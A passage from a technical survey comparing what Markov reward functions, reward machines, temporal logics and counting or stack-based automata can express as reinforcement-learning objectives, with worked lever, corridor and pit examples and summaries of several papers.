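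Rewards could express clearly more tasks in the looser version, where acceptable policies had to be only near-optimal rather than exactly optimal. In the lever environment, rewards can make nine of the 15 sets of policies exactly optimal. The looser version adds the four sets that exclude a single policy. For example, "use red at one station or both" excludes only "always blue". A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives the three acceptable policies returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and "always blue" a return of 0. Rewards still cannot express the other two sets, "a different colour at each station" and "the same colour at both". The looser version also has a drawback, since an agent that maximises the reward for red will always choose red at both stations, although Alice had no preference among the three acceptable policies.

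In a second experiment, a robot had to learn a route on a 4 by 3 grid with a goal and a fire, slipping sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Under both, when the robot is next to the fire, it never heads along it but steers at right angles to that direction until a slip carries it past. The robot used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. With a reward function from the algorithm, it quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from Alice's policies, on average over 50 runs, because those rewards favour somewhat different behaviour. Alice had to know the right policies to produce the algorithm's rewards, which gave them a large advantage in this comparison.

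### Trade-offs, gambles and options the agent never uses

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of request that designers do make. They require a reward function to reproduce the whole ordering of policies.

In multi-objective tasks, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can reproduce the resulting ordering only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose that in the button world L waters one plant and R waters another, and the agent should maximize the smaller of the two plants' expected discounted water totals. With γ = 0.9, "always L" and "always R" both score 0, because one plant gets nothing. Choosing between L and R with equal probability scores 5, because each plant gets an expected total of 5. But under a single Markov reward function, the random policy's return is halfway between those of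 "always L" and "always R", so it can't beat both.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses a second reward function to express the two-state task. If each pull of a blue lever counts 1, the discounted totals are 0 for "always red", 4.74 and 5.26 for the two acceptable policies, and 10 for "always blue". Alice can therefore ask for a total between 2 and 8. One reward function sets the minimum, and the other, with the signs reversed, sets the maximum. A single reward function can make more blue better or less blue better, but it can't favour an amount in the middle. Miura proves that enough reward functions, each with a minimum return, can capture any set of deterministic memoryless policies, provided no acceptable policy has the same discounted visits to states and actions as an unacceptable one.

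In a risk-sensitive task, the agent should be careful with gambles. A designer might prefer a sure reward of 5 to a coin toss between 11 and 0, even though the coin toss averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by maximising the expected value of a function of the total reward that flattens out, such as its square root. An agent that has collected nothing so far then takes the sure 5, since √5 is 2.24 while √11 and √0 average 1.66. If it has already collected 100, it should gamble (ignoring discounting), because √105 is 10.25 while √111 and √100 average 10.27. The right choice depends on past rewards, which the state doesn't record.

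Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward function's return can be the square root of another's. The theorem includes sequences that a particular environment makes impossible. If only possible sequences count, and the environment branches like a tree so that each state reveals how the agent got there, a designer can rewrite the rewards to produce the square root or any other transformation.

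Their last kind, "modal" tasks, depends on what the agent could have done. For example, "always be able to return to the start" doesn't require the agent to return, only to avoid any place from which it can't. In any one environment, a Markov reward function can express this by penalising every state with no way back. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function works in all environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. This limit is different from that of the levers. The designer has to find every dead end in advance, even though the agent was supposed to explore the environment for itself.

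LTL doesn't help, because the truth of an LTL formula depends only on what actually happens. Suppose a robot walks through a door and never tries to go back. Its movements are the same whether or not the door locks behind it, so every LTL formula about those movements has the same truth value in both cases. The formula G F start is too strict, since it requires the robot to keep returning rather than just be able to. A designer could add a proposition "can return" to the labelling function, but would still have to work out which states the robot can return from. Skalse and Abate point instead to computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that can describe possible futures as well as the actual one.

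### Which of these tasks are reasonable goals?

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from a designer's preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between them. The environment plays no part at this stage. The paper proves that a Markov reward function can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
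- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which of them the designer prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

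The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee that a utility function u represents the preferences. With u, the fifth axiom becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr)$$

where t · A means "t, then A". Now let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and call the utility of the single step t its reward, r(t). The equation turns into u(t · A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is a discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Without the fifth axiom, a designer can still reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but that reward depends on the whole history.

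The paper also assumes that a policy's rank comes from the histories it produces. It therefore treats policies that differ only in an unreached state as interchangeable, and rejects a counterexample from Abel and colleagues in which only one of two such policies is acceptable. Miura excludes such cases too. The objection is convincing because Alice could never observe what she was asking for. It also rules out "always move in the same direction" as a counterexample when the start is fixed.

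This objection does not apply to the lever task, the loop round the obstacle, or the one-direction task with a free choice of start, because in each an unacceptable policy that ties with the acceptable ones produces visibly different events. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* accepts that Markov rewards can't express the lever task and traces the failure to the fifth axiom. Alice prefers blue at B after red at A, and red at B after blue at A. The step at A therefore reverses her preference at B, whereas γ(t) can only weaken or cancel it.

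Other tasks break other axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a designer who regards one outcome as so unsafe that no gain justifies any chance of it. This violates continuity, because no lottery that includes the unsafe outcome is exactly as good as a safe but mediocre outcome. The paper shows that such preferences need two numbers, with safety compared first and reward used only to break ties. In a single known environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty for the unsafe outcome still makes the right policy optimal, but it can't reproduce the whole preference ordering.

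| Task | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Prefer one of two policies that differ only in a state never reached | Policies that produce the same histories tie |
| Use each colour at exactly one station | Temporal γ-indifference |
| Go all the way round, in either direction | Temporal γ-indifference |
| Maximise the expected square root of total reward | Temporal γ-indifference |
| Do the best for the plant that gets less water | Independence |
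| Put safety before any amount of reward | Continuity |
| Always be able to return to the start | Preferences concern only histories |

A goal can break the fifth axiom and still be rational. For example, someone can coherently want one lever of each colour, or want a robot to visit the fridge after the table. The axiom rules out these goals and many temporal-logic tasks because it excludes any goal in which past events change what is worth doing next. However, whether an event counts as past depends on what the state records. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* cites a 2022 follow-up by Abel and others, who resolve the lever counterexample by adding information to the state.

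## Does adding memory to the state remove the difference?

Adding memory to the state usually removes the difference for one task at a time, because whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state records. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019), a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and is still waiting. This reward depends on history if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but it becomes Markov if the state also includes a bit that is set to 1 while a request is outstanding.

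Memory also solves the lever problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) did this in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* with a simple procedure for constructing states. For example, the state can record the colour of the last lever the agent pulled, or "none" at the start, with a reward of 1 for every change of colour. The first pull earns nothing, so an optimal agent may start with either colour, but after that it has to alternate. Since the stations alternate too, it always uses one colour at A and the other at B.

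### Building the memory for one task

Suppose a robot has the task "go to the table and then to the fridge", F(table ∧ F fridge), in a corridor of three cells, with the fridge on the left, an empty cell in the middle and the table on the right. The robot starts in the middle. A deterministic memoryless policy always fails this task because it has to pick one direction for the middle cell. If it picks left, the robot never reaches the table. If it picks right, the robot reaches the table but never the fridge, because it heads for the table again each time it comes back to the middle.

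Randomising rescues the memoryless robot. Suppose it tosses a coin whenever it is in the middle and steps back whenever it is at either end. Sooner or later it visits the table, and sooner or later after that the fridge, so its satisfaction probability is 1. It is slow, though. If it heads for the table with probability p, it needs on average

$$\frac{2}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

steps, which is 7 at best (for p = 1/2), while a robot with memory needs 3. A Markov reward function on the three cells can't single out the coin-tossing policy either. Some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal too, and all of those fail.

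An automaton supplies the missing memory. For this formula it needs three internal states:

- q₀: the robot has not yet been to the table.
- q₁: the robot has been to the table but not yet to the fridge afterwards.
- q₂: the robot has finished.

The automaton starts in q₀ and reads the label of each cell the robot occupies, including the first. "Table" moves it from q₀ to q₁, "fridge" moves it from q₁ to q₂, and nothing else changes its internal state. Visiting the fridge before the table therefore has no effect.

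The product environment pairs every cell with every internal state. If the robot takes action a in the pair (s, q), the probability that it lands in (s′, q′) is

$$P'\bigl((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\bigr) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, \text{label}(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where P gives the original probabilities and δ is the automaton's rule for changing its internal state. The robot moves exactly as before, and the automaton keeps pace with it. The reward is 1 for the step that takes the automaton from q₁ to q₂ and 0 for every other step. It depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is a Markov reward function in the product environment.

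| Step | Cell | Internal state | Best action | Reward for the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | middle | q₀ | right | 0 |
| 1 | table | q₁ | left | 0 |
| 2 | middle | q₁ | left | 1 |
| 3 | fridge | q₂ | any | 0 |

The robot is in the middle cell at steps 0 and 2, but in two different pairs, so a memoryless policy over pairs can go right the first time and left the second. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.81, compared with an expected return of 0.57 for the coin-tossing robot. The formula ranks the two equally because both succeed with probability 1, but the discounted reward also favors speed.

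In the 5 by 5 room, combining the 25 squares with the same three internal states gives 75 pairs, two of which never occur. The robot can't be at the table in q₀, because arriving there moves the automaton to q₁, and for the same reason it can't be at the fridge in q₁. An optimal policy amounts to two maps of the room, one with directions to the table and one with directions to the fridge, and the internal state determines which map applies.

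### From past-looking formulas to reward machines

This construction is older than most work on teaching temporal logic to learning agents. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed that designers can usually find states that make a robot's movements Markov, but often struggle to find states that make its rewards Markov. Designers had been adding variables by hand to track simple requests, and keeping the result small takes "considerable cleverness". In their method, the designer instead attaches numbers to formulas, and an algorithm works out what to record.

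Their formulas describe the past, using "previously", "once" and "since" instead of "next", "eventually" and "until", because an agent should be rewarded for what it has already done. For example, under the formula "fridge, and once table", the robot gets a reward whenever it is at the fridge and has been to the table before. Even for a simple goal, the designer has to choose whether to give the reward at every step at which the goal holds, only at the first such step, at every step from then on, or at most once every so many steps. Each choice has its own formula.

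The algorithm computes what must have been true one step ago for a formula to be true now, then does the same for the resulting formula. One example gives a reward if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The original environment has four states, one for each combination of P and Q. Recording P's previous two values in every state would give 16 extended states, but the algorithm creates only 12, because if Q is false now, there is no reward at this step and the value of P two steps ago will never matter again.

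*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011, first published in 2006) adapted the idea to planning programs that search forward from a starting state and examine only a fraction of the environment. Building the whole product in advance would defeat the purpose of searching only a fraction, so the method uses forward-looking formulas with a special symbol for "reward now" and creates each extended state only when the search reaches it. In the paper's smallest example, the agent earns a reward only the first time p is true. One extra bit, recording whether p has been true before, turns two states into four.

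Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) took the next step by using standard automata in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*. They start from a list of formulas about finite sequences, each with a reward attached. The agent receives that reward whenever the history so far satisfies the formula. Each formula gets its own automaton, and the product environment combines all the automata with the original states. They prove that this product is equivalent to the original problem, and that it is as small as possible if each automaton is. A designer can add a formula by adding one automaton, without changing the others.

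If a robot is rewarded whenever its history satisfies a formula, the rewards may never stop. Once the robot has been to the table and then the fridge, F(table ∧ F fridge) is true of every longer history too. The 2017 paper's solution is a "stop" action, after which nothing more can happen and the agent receives its rewards for the complete sequence. For a similar task, taking coffee to an office, *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, adds a clause to the formula that allows the robot to reach the office after getting coffee only at the final step.

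A reward machine combines memory and rewards in one automaton. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an automaton that reads the propositions true at each step, updates its internal state and outputs a reward function for that step. An ordinary Markov reward function is a reward machine with one internal state. In the paper's main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot gets the coffee. From u₁, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. The rewards are not Markov in the original environment, but they are Markov in the product, where each state pairs an environment state with a machine state.

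Designers can draw reward machines directly or derive them from formulas. Camacho and colleagues translate several temporal logics, regular expressions and parts of some programming languages into automata, and then into reward machines, so that the same learning method works for all of them.

The size of the rewards still matters. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, suggest a reward of 1 for success and minus infinity for a violation, and state that an optimal policy will then satisfy the formula if this is possible. These rewards work only if some policy is certain to succeed. Suppose the robot should reach the charger without touching the chair, but every route carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision. Any attempt then has an expected return of minus infinity, so the robot does better by never moving, which has a return of 0.

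### Rewriting the formula after each step

Formula progression offers a more direct view of what the memory contains. After each step, it rewrites the formula so that it states what remains to be done. Thiébaux and colleagues build their extended states this way, and Brafman and colleagues use a similar step-by-step rule to build automata. For LTL the rules are:

- A proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on the current step.
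- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ: either the current step starts to fulfil φ, or the task is still open.
- G φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ φ U ψ).

"And", "or" and "not" stay in place while the rules rewrite their parts.

On an empty square, F(table ∧ F fridge) doesn't change, because "table" becomes "false", which makes the whole bracket false. At the table, the bracket becomes "true ∧ (false ∨ F fridge)", which is just F fridge, so the full result is F fridge ∨ F(table ∧ F fridge). Satisfying the second half requires visiting the fridge, which is enough to satisfy the first, so the formula simplifies to F fridge. At the fridge, F fridge becomes "true".

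Only three formulas ever appear, and they correspond exactly to the automaton's internal states: the original formula to q₀, F fridge to q₁, and "true" to q₂. Each internal state therefore represents the remaining task, and two histories can share an internal state if they leave the same task to do.

Progression also detects failure. If the robot touches the table before it reaches the charger, (¬table) U charger becomes "false" and stays false. Progression never reduces the patrol formula G F(table ∧ F fridge) to "true", because the whole patrol task still remains after any finite stretch of patrolling, so there is no moment of completion to reward. Tasks like this need other translations into rewards, which a later section covers.

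### What the memory costs

Progression also helps to explain how large an automaton can get. A formula of ℓ symbols has at most ℓ parts that are themselves formulas. Every rewritten version combines some of those parts with "and", "or" and "not", and there are at most

$$2^{2^{\ell}}$$

such combinations with different meanings. This growth is doubly exponential. F(table ∧ F fridge) has five symbols, so the bound is 2³², or about 4.3 billion internal states, although it needs only three. Brafman and colleagues give a doubly exponential worst case for their formulas too, but report that the automata are manageable in most cases. Alechina and Logan point out that the product environment inherits the worst case, so the learner pays for it as well.

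Backward-looking formulas add fewer states in the worst case than forward-looking formulas of the same length. Bacchus and colleagues show that their method multiplies the number of states by at most 2^ℓ, because it only has to record which parts of the formula are true of the history so far. Camacho and colleagues quote a doubly exponential bound for these formulas too, but by this argument a single exponential is enough. However, some forward-looking formulas need doubly exponential automata, so rewriting them to look backward must make them exponentially longer.

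Even singly exponential growth can make the state space too large. If the agent is rewarded whenever P was true exactly k steps ago, the state has to record P's value at each of the last k steps, because each value determines a later reward. Bacchus and colleagues conclude that this takes 2ᵏ different labels. For k = 20, that is over a million labels, so the room's 25 squares would become about 26 million pairs of squares and labels.

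Simple tasks can also require many internal states. "Visit both the table and the fridge" needs four, one for each combination of places already visited. Visiting ten places in any order needs 1,024. If a designer rewards several formulas at once, the sizes of their automata multiply.

Each task also needs its own memory. The three internal states for "table, then fridge" don't record whether the robot has ever touched the chair, so they can't be used to reward it for avoiding the chair. Every finite-trace formula has a finite automaton, but no single finite memory is enough for all formulas. A memory with h internal states is too small for "P was true k steps ago" when 2ᵏ is greater than h.

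The earlier counting argument leads to the same conclusion. In the button world, Markov rewards can express three tasks. With ten internal states added, they can express at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049, but the number of temporal-logic tasks is infinite. Wang and colleagues' claim therefore still holds after any fixed addition to the state, and fails only if the designer may choose the memory after choosing the task.

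Some rewards depend on more than any finite automaton can record. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a state. Alechina and Logan describe newer machines that add a stack or counters. A machine with two counters can represent anything a computer program can compute, but the counters can grow without limit, so the product environment may have infinitely many states.

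### Is the state at fault?

One could conclude that the original limit arose only because the designer left something out of the state, and that Markov rewards work once it is added. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) describes the result of Abel and colleagues as showing that Markov rewards can't encode some behaviours "under certain state representations". Abel and colleagues defend Markov rewards as an intuitive measure of immediate worth, given an appropriate description of the situation.

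This is right about what rewards can express, but it makes the designer's job sound easier than it is. The room's 25 squares contain everything needed to predict where the robot will go next. They are inadequate only for particular tasks, and each of those tasks needs a different addition to the state. The only addition that suits every task is the full history, and after ten steps the robot could have taken any of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of actions. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

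The advice to use a better state isn't much help until someone works out which three internal states to add. A formula of five symbols determines them, and software can construct them from the formula. The main advantage of the logic for a designer is that it supplies memory they would otherwise have to invent. The designer still has to provide a labelling function, and the agent has to be able to detect the table and the fridge while it works.

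Memory can also come from sources other than a formula. Hyde and Santos mention agents that play Atari games from several successive frames at once, and agents with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from step to step. The memory in both approaches is often bulky and hard to interpret.

Their method recovers a reward machine from recorded experience. It looks for conflicts, in which the same action leads from the same state to the same next state but earns different rewards. It then tries to explain all the conflicts with two internal states, then with three, and so on until it succeeds. This suits an agent facing an unknown reward that depends on history. It doesn't help a designer who has yet to specify such a reward, because the method needs existing rewards to learn from.

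Memory also doesn't repair every failure of Markov rewards. In the example with two plants, the agent should maximise the smaller of their expected water totals. An agent that tosses a coin once and then presses the chosen button for ever does better than "always L" or "always R". But even if the rewards depend on the full history, this agent's expected return is the average of the returns for "always L" and "always R", so a reward function can't rank it above both. Memory helps when the value of an action depends on what has already happened, but this task requires comparing averages over different possible histories, which LTL doesn't address either.

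### Agents whose state is the whole text

Some agents already carry their full history in the state. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a common way of applying reinforcement learning to such models, in which the state consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) specifies that the action is the next token, the next state is the old text with that token added, and a score for the whole response becomes the reward for the final step, when the model ends its text. This reward is Markov even if the score depends on every word, because the state at that step contains the whole text.

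The definitions in these papers imply that any temporal-logic task about the finished text can already be expressed as a Markov reward for such an agent, though none of the papers discusses temporal logic. Suppose the model should state a price and later a delivery date, F(price ∧ F date). The trainer can give a reward of 1 at the end if the text satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, without adding an automaton to the state. The same state never occurs twice within one text, so a memoryless policy can do anything a history-dependent one can.

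The contrast between finitely many reward tasks and infinitely many temporal ones also disappears if texts have a maximum length. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) defines states as token sequences up to such a limit, so there are only finitely many possible texts, and formulas about them can have only finitely many meanings. Both numbers are enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states. A model will hardly ever see the same long text twice in training, so it can't learn each state's value separately and has to generalise from similar states.

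Processing a long state also takes a lot of computation. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) notes that the computation in standard models grows with the square of the text's length, and proposes that a model reason from a state of constant size instead. This can bring the original problem back. If the price is no longer in the text the model can read, the state doesn't show whether the price or the delivery date should come next. The model would have to carry forward a short note, such as "price done, date still to come", which is the same information as q₁ in the automaton.

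## What can reward functions express that temporal logic cannot?

Markov rewards can rank policies by degree, whereas an LTL formula is only true or false of each course of events. Rewards can therefore express some tasks that LTL can't, and the reverse is also true. Subramani and colleagues worked out such limits for 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

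They compare each of 17 formalisms with every other. A task here is an ordering of all memoryless policies, including randomised ones. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering the other can. To prove that it can't, it is enough to find one environment and one ordering that the other can produce there and it can't. For LTL, they make every possible transition (state, action and next state) a separate proposition, so poor labels can't explain its failures.

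### Ranking three policies

Suppose the button world has three buttons, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the policies "always A", "always B" and "always C" have returns of 10, 0 and −10, so a Markov reward function ranks them in that order. No LTL formula can produce this ranking, because each policy produces a single course of events and so satisfies the formula with probability 1 or 0. If "always A" ranks above "always B", the formula must be true for A and false for B, so no policy can rank below "always B". In any deterministic environment with a fixed start, a formula can sort the deterministic policies into at most two classes.

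A formula can distinguish more finely between policies when they are randomised. The formula A, "press A now", ranks them by how likely they are to press A first, but it still ranks "always B" and "always C" equally.

A designer therefore needs more than one formula to specify that the robot should end up at the charger, or failing that the table, or failing that the chair. The designer could attach a reward to each of several formulas, as Brafman and colleagues do, but the ranking would then come from the sum of the rewards rather than from any formula.

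### Ranking mixed policies above uniform ones

Subramani and colleagues give an example of a policy ordering that Markov rewards can't produce. They adapt the task of using each colour of lever at exactly one station so that the agent starts at either station with equal probability. The two "mixed" policies, which use a different colour at each station, should tie with each other and beat the two "uniform" policies, "always red" and "always blue". A reward machine that gives 1 for every change of colour produces this ordering. If γ = 0.9, the mixed policies have a return of 9 and the uniform policies have a return of 0.

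LTL can do it too. Their formula is

(red → X blue) ∧ (blue → X red)

They describe the formula as requiring each colour always to follow the other, but without a G in front, it concerns only the first two pulls. This is enough to rank the four deterministic policies, because the first two pulls show what a policy does at both stations. But the G makes a large difference for imperfect agents. An agent that aims for red at A and blue at B, and gets each pull right with probability 0.9, satisfies the formula with probability 0.82 as written and probability 0 with the G added.

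A single Markov reward function is also enough if the agent maximises the absolute value of its expected return. If red at A and blue at B each earn −1 and the other two pulls each earn +1, the mixed policies have expected returns of −10 and +10, and the uniform ones have 0.

### An ordering that LTL can produce and reward machines cannot

Suppose a robot stands next to a pit. At each step it can stay where it is or enter the pit, which it can never leave. Under a memoryless policy, the robot enters with some fixed probability α at each step. If α = 0, the formula G ¬pit is satisfied with probability 1. For any larger α, the robot is certain to enter eventually, so the satisfaction probability is 0.

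The formula therefore ranks the policy with α = 0 first and ranks all the others equally below it. Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward machine can produce this ordering. The table shows the results of giving a reward of 1 for every step that begins outside the pit, with γ = 0.9.

| Chance of stepping in (α) | Satisfaction probability | Expected discounted return | Long-run average reward |
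|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The discounted return falls smoothly as α rises, and choosing other rewards can't make it jump at α = 0. A reward machine has finitely many internal states, so its rewards are bounded, and discounting makes the rewards after some late step add almost nothing to the return. If α is small enough, the robot will almost certainly still be outside the pit at that step, so its return is almost the same as for α = 0. Therefore, if a reward machine gives all policies with α above 0 the same return, it must give the policy with α = 0 that return too and can't rank it higher.

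The reward machine fails only to reproduce the ties in the formula's ranking. Both objectives make "never step in" the best policy, and most designers would prefer the machine's ranking of the other policies. As with G L in the button world, an agent gets no credit under the formula for making mistakes only rarely. Alechina and Logan suggest a reward of minus infinity for violations, which would reproduce the formula's ranking, but a reward machine's rewards must be finite.

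Limit-average rewards can produce this ordering, but events that happen only at the beginning do not affect the average. Suppose a robot can go past either the table or the chair to reach the charger, and then stays at the charger. Both routes have the same long-run average reward. Markov rewards and LTL can both express a preference for one route.

None of these formalisms can express a threshold on probability. Suppose the agent chooses once between A and B, and the designer wants it to choose A with probability at least one half but has no further preference. A coin toss should then be as good as choosing A for certain, and both should be better than choosing B for certain. If an objective scores each course of events and averages the scores, the coin toss scores halfway between A and B, so it can equal A's score only if B does too. An objective that applies a cut-off to the expected return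 can express this task.

| Ordering | Markov rewards | Reward machines | LTL | Limit-average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three deterministic policies in strict order | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mixed policies above uniform ones | no | yes | yes | no |
| Never stepping into the pit above everything else, with all else tied | no | no | yes | yes |
| One of two routes to the same place | yes | yes | yes | no |
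| Choosing A at least half the time | no | no | no | no |

### Expressive power and ease of use

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Five of the more practical formalisms can each express an ordering of policies that the other four can't: LTL, reward machines, limit-average rewards, Markov rewards with a function applied to the expected return, and regularised rewards, which add a term for how random the policy is.

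Some formalisms can express everything that LTL and reward machines can, but their requirements are unrealistic. One combines the expected returns of many reward functions. Its full expressive power requires a separate reward function for every possible transition, which is 25 × 5 × 25 = 3,125 functions in the room. Another uses rewards that give every infinite sequence of events a different return, then applies an arbitrary function to that return. This requires infinitely precise numbers, which computers can't store.

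The conclusion is partly a matter of judgement, because Subramani and colleagues prove what each formalism can express but only "suspect" that the most expressive ones are intractable. They list the trade-off between expressive power and tractability among the things they didn't assess.

They consider only memoryless policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. This excludes the policies with memory that many temporal tasks require. For example, their comparison doesn't rank the three-step policy for visiting the table and then the fridge in the corridor, because that policy needs memory.

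The negative results still hold when history-dependent policies are included. If two objectives rank memoryless policies differently, adding more policies to the ranking can't remove that difference. So neither LTL nor Markov rewards can express everything the other can, whether or not policies have memory.

Several of the broadest formalisms rank policies only by their expected discounted number of visits to each transition. They can express everything that reward machines can when policies are memoryless, but not when policies can depend on history. Suppose one agent in the two-button world tosses a coin once and presses the chosen button forever, while another tosses a coin before every press. With γ = 0.9, both have an expected discounted total of 5 presses of L and 5 of R, so these formalisms must rank them equally. A reward machine that gives 1 for every change of button gives the first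 agent a return of 0 and the second an expected return of 4.5. Subramani and colleagues leave a number of the comparisons for history-dependent policies open.

### Sums, even steps and matching counts

LTL can't add up quantities such as steps or energy. The formula F charger ("eventually reach the charger") is true whether the robot takes 3 steps or 300, whereas a reward of −1 per step favours the shorter route. A formula can set a deadline. For example, charger ∨ X(charger ∨ X charger) means "reach the charger within two steps". But every deadline needs its own formula, and none of them means "as few steps as possible" or "with as little energy as possible".

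LTL also can't express "press L at every even step" if the agent may press either button at odd steps. To see why, consider the sequences in which the agent presses R exactly once, at step i, and L at all other steps. The agent completes the task if i is odd and fails if i is even. But a formula with k "next" operators has the same truth value for every i greater than k. Each "next" looks only one step further ahead, and "until" doesn't help, because while the R is still far away its two parts keep the same truth values from one step to the next. No formula can therefore tell odd i from even i when i is large. ("Eventually" and "always" are special cases of "until", so they don't help either.)

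Linear temporal logic can express strict alternation between L and R because the last press determines the next one, so the agent doesn't need to know whether the step is even. An automaton can track even and odd steps with just two states, so a reward machine can penalise every R at an even step. Linear dynamic logic, which Brafman and colleagues use alongside LTLf, adds regular expressions and can also forbid R at even steps.

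Neither LTL nor reward machines can express tasks that require matching unbounded counts. Suppose the agent has to press L some number of times and then R the same number of times. An automaton with h states must end up in the same state after two different numbers of L's between 0 and h. If those numbers are 3 and 5, it can't accept three L's and three R's without also accepting five L's and three R's. Every LTL formula can be translated into a finite automaton, so LTL has the same limit.

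### Machines that can count

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. The next internal state and the reward depend on the current internal state, the latest event and the top symbol. To match counts, the machine adds a symbol for each L and removes one for each R. A stack could also check that a robot returns from the fridge by the route it took there, since the most recent move is always on top. As with unbounded counters, the product environment may be infinite. A single stack can't match three counts in a row, such as equal numbers of A's, then B's, then C's.

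Counting reward automata use counters instead of a stack. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* that these automata can test only whether a counter is zero. Suppose an agent sees the letter A several times, then B, and should next go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. A counting automaton needs about M separate branches for this task, as does an ordinary reward machine.

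Donnelly and colleagues use a language designed for checking programs while they run. Its specifications can store a number from an event, change it and compare it with another, so "if n < M, then C, else D" has the same length whatever M is. As the agent acts, a monitor rewrites the specification into what remains to be done, much as formula progression does for LTL. The agent sees the rewritten specification as part of its state.

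In Donnelly and colleagues' main experiment, an agent on a grid of letters reads a number N at A, then has to visit B, then C, and then make N visits to D. It fails if it visits a letter out of order. The agent learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Agents using counting reward automata failed for N above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had defined the automata's events for numbers up to 3. For those smaller numbers, agents using one version of the counting automata learned faster.

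The experiment is evidence that the language makes tasks easier to specify, but it doesn't show that agents can learn unbounded ones. With N at most 10, an ordinary reward machine with 33 internal states could express the same task: one for the start, ten each for the stages before B, before C and during the visits to D, and two for success and failure. Without a limit on N, the monitor can have infinitely many states, and Q-learning with a table of values is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy. A further test confirmed that the agent needs to see the monitor's state. In an earlier framework that hides it, the agent didn't learn the task reliably even with N fixed at 1.

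### Formulas about numbers

Other extensions let formulas refer to measurements. In *Do It for HER*, an arithmetic condition can take the place of a proposition. For a car at position (x, y), for example, (x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03² means that the car is within 0.03 of the point (a, b). A general-purpose solver checks the condition at each step, so the designer doesn't have to program a labelling function.

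The full logic can also compare a quantity with its own next value, but then no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable, so the paper drops these comparisons. The remaining logic translates into ordinary LTLf if each condition becomes a proposition. It can therefore describe more kinds of conditions, but it has no more memory than LTLf and still can't match unbounded counts.

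In the paper's hardest parking task, a simulated car has to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given spot, facing the right way. The agent earns a reward only for completing the whole task, which makes the task hard to learn. Of four training methods, each tested in 20 runs, only one produced a successful policy. It reused experience in two ways, by treating it as if the automaton had been in a different internal state and as if the place the car reached had been the goal.

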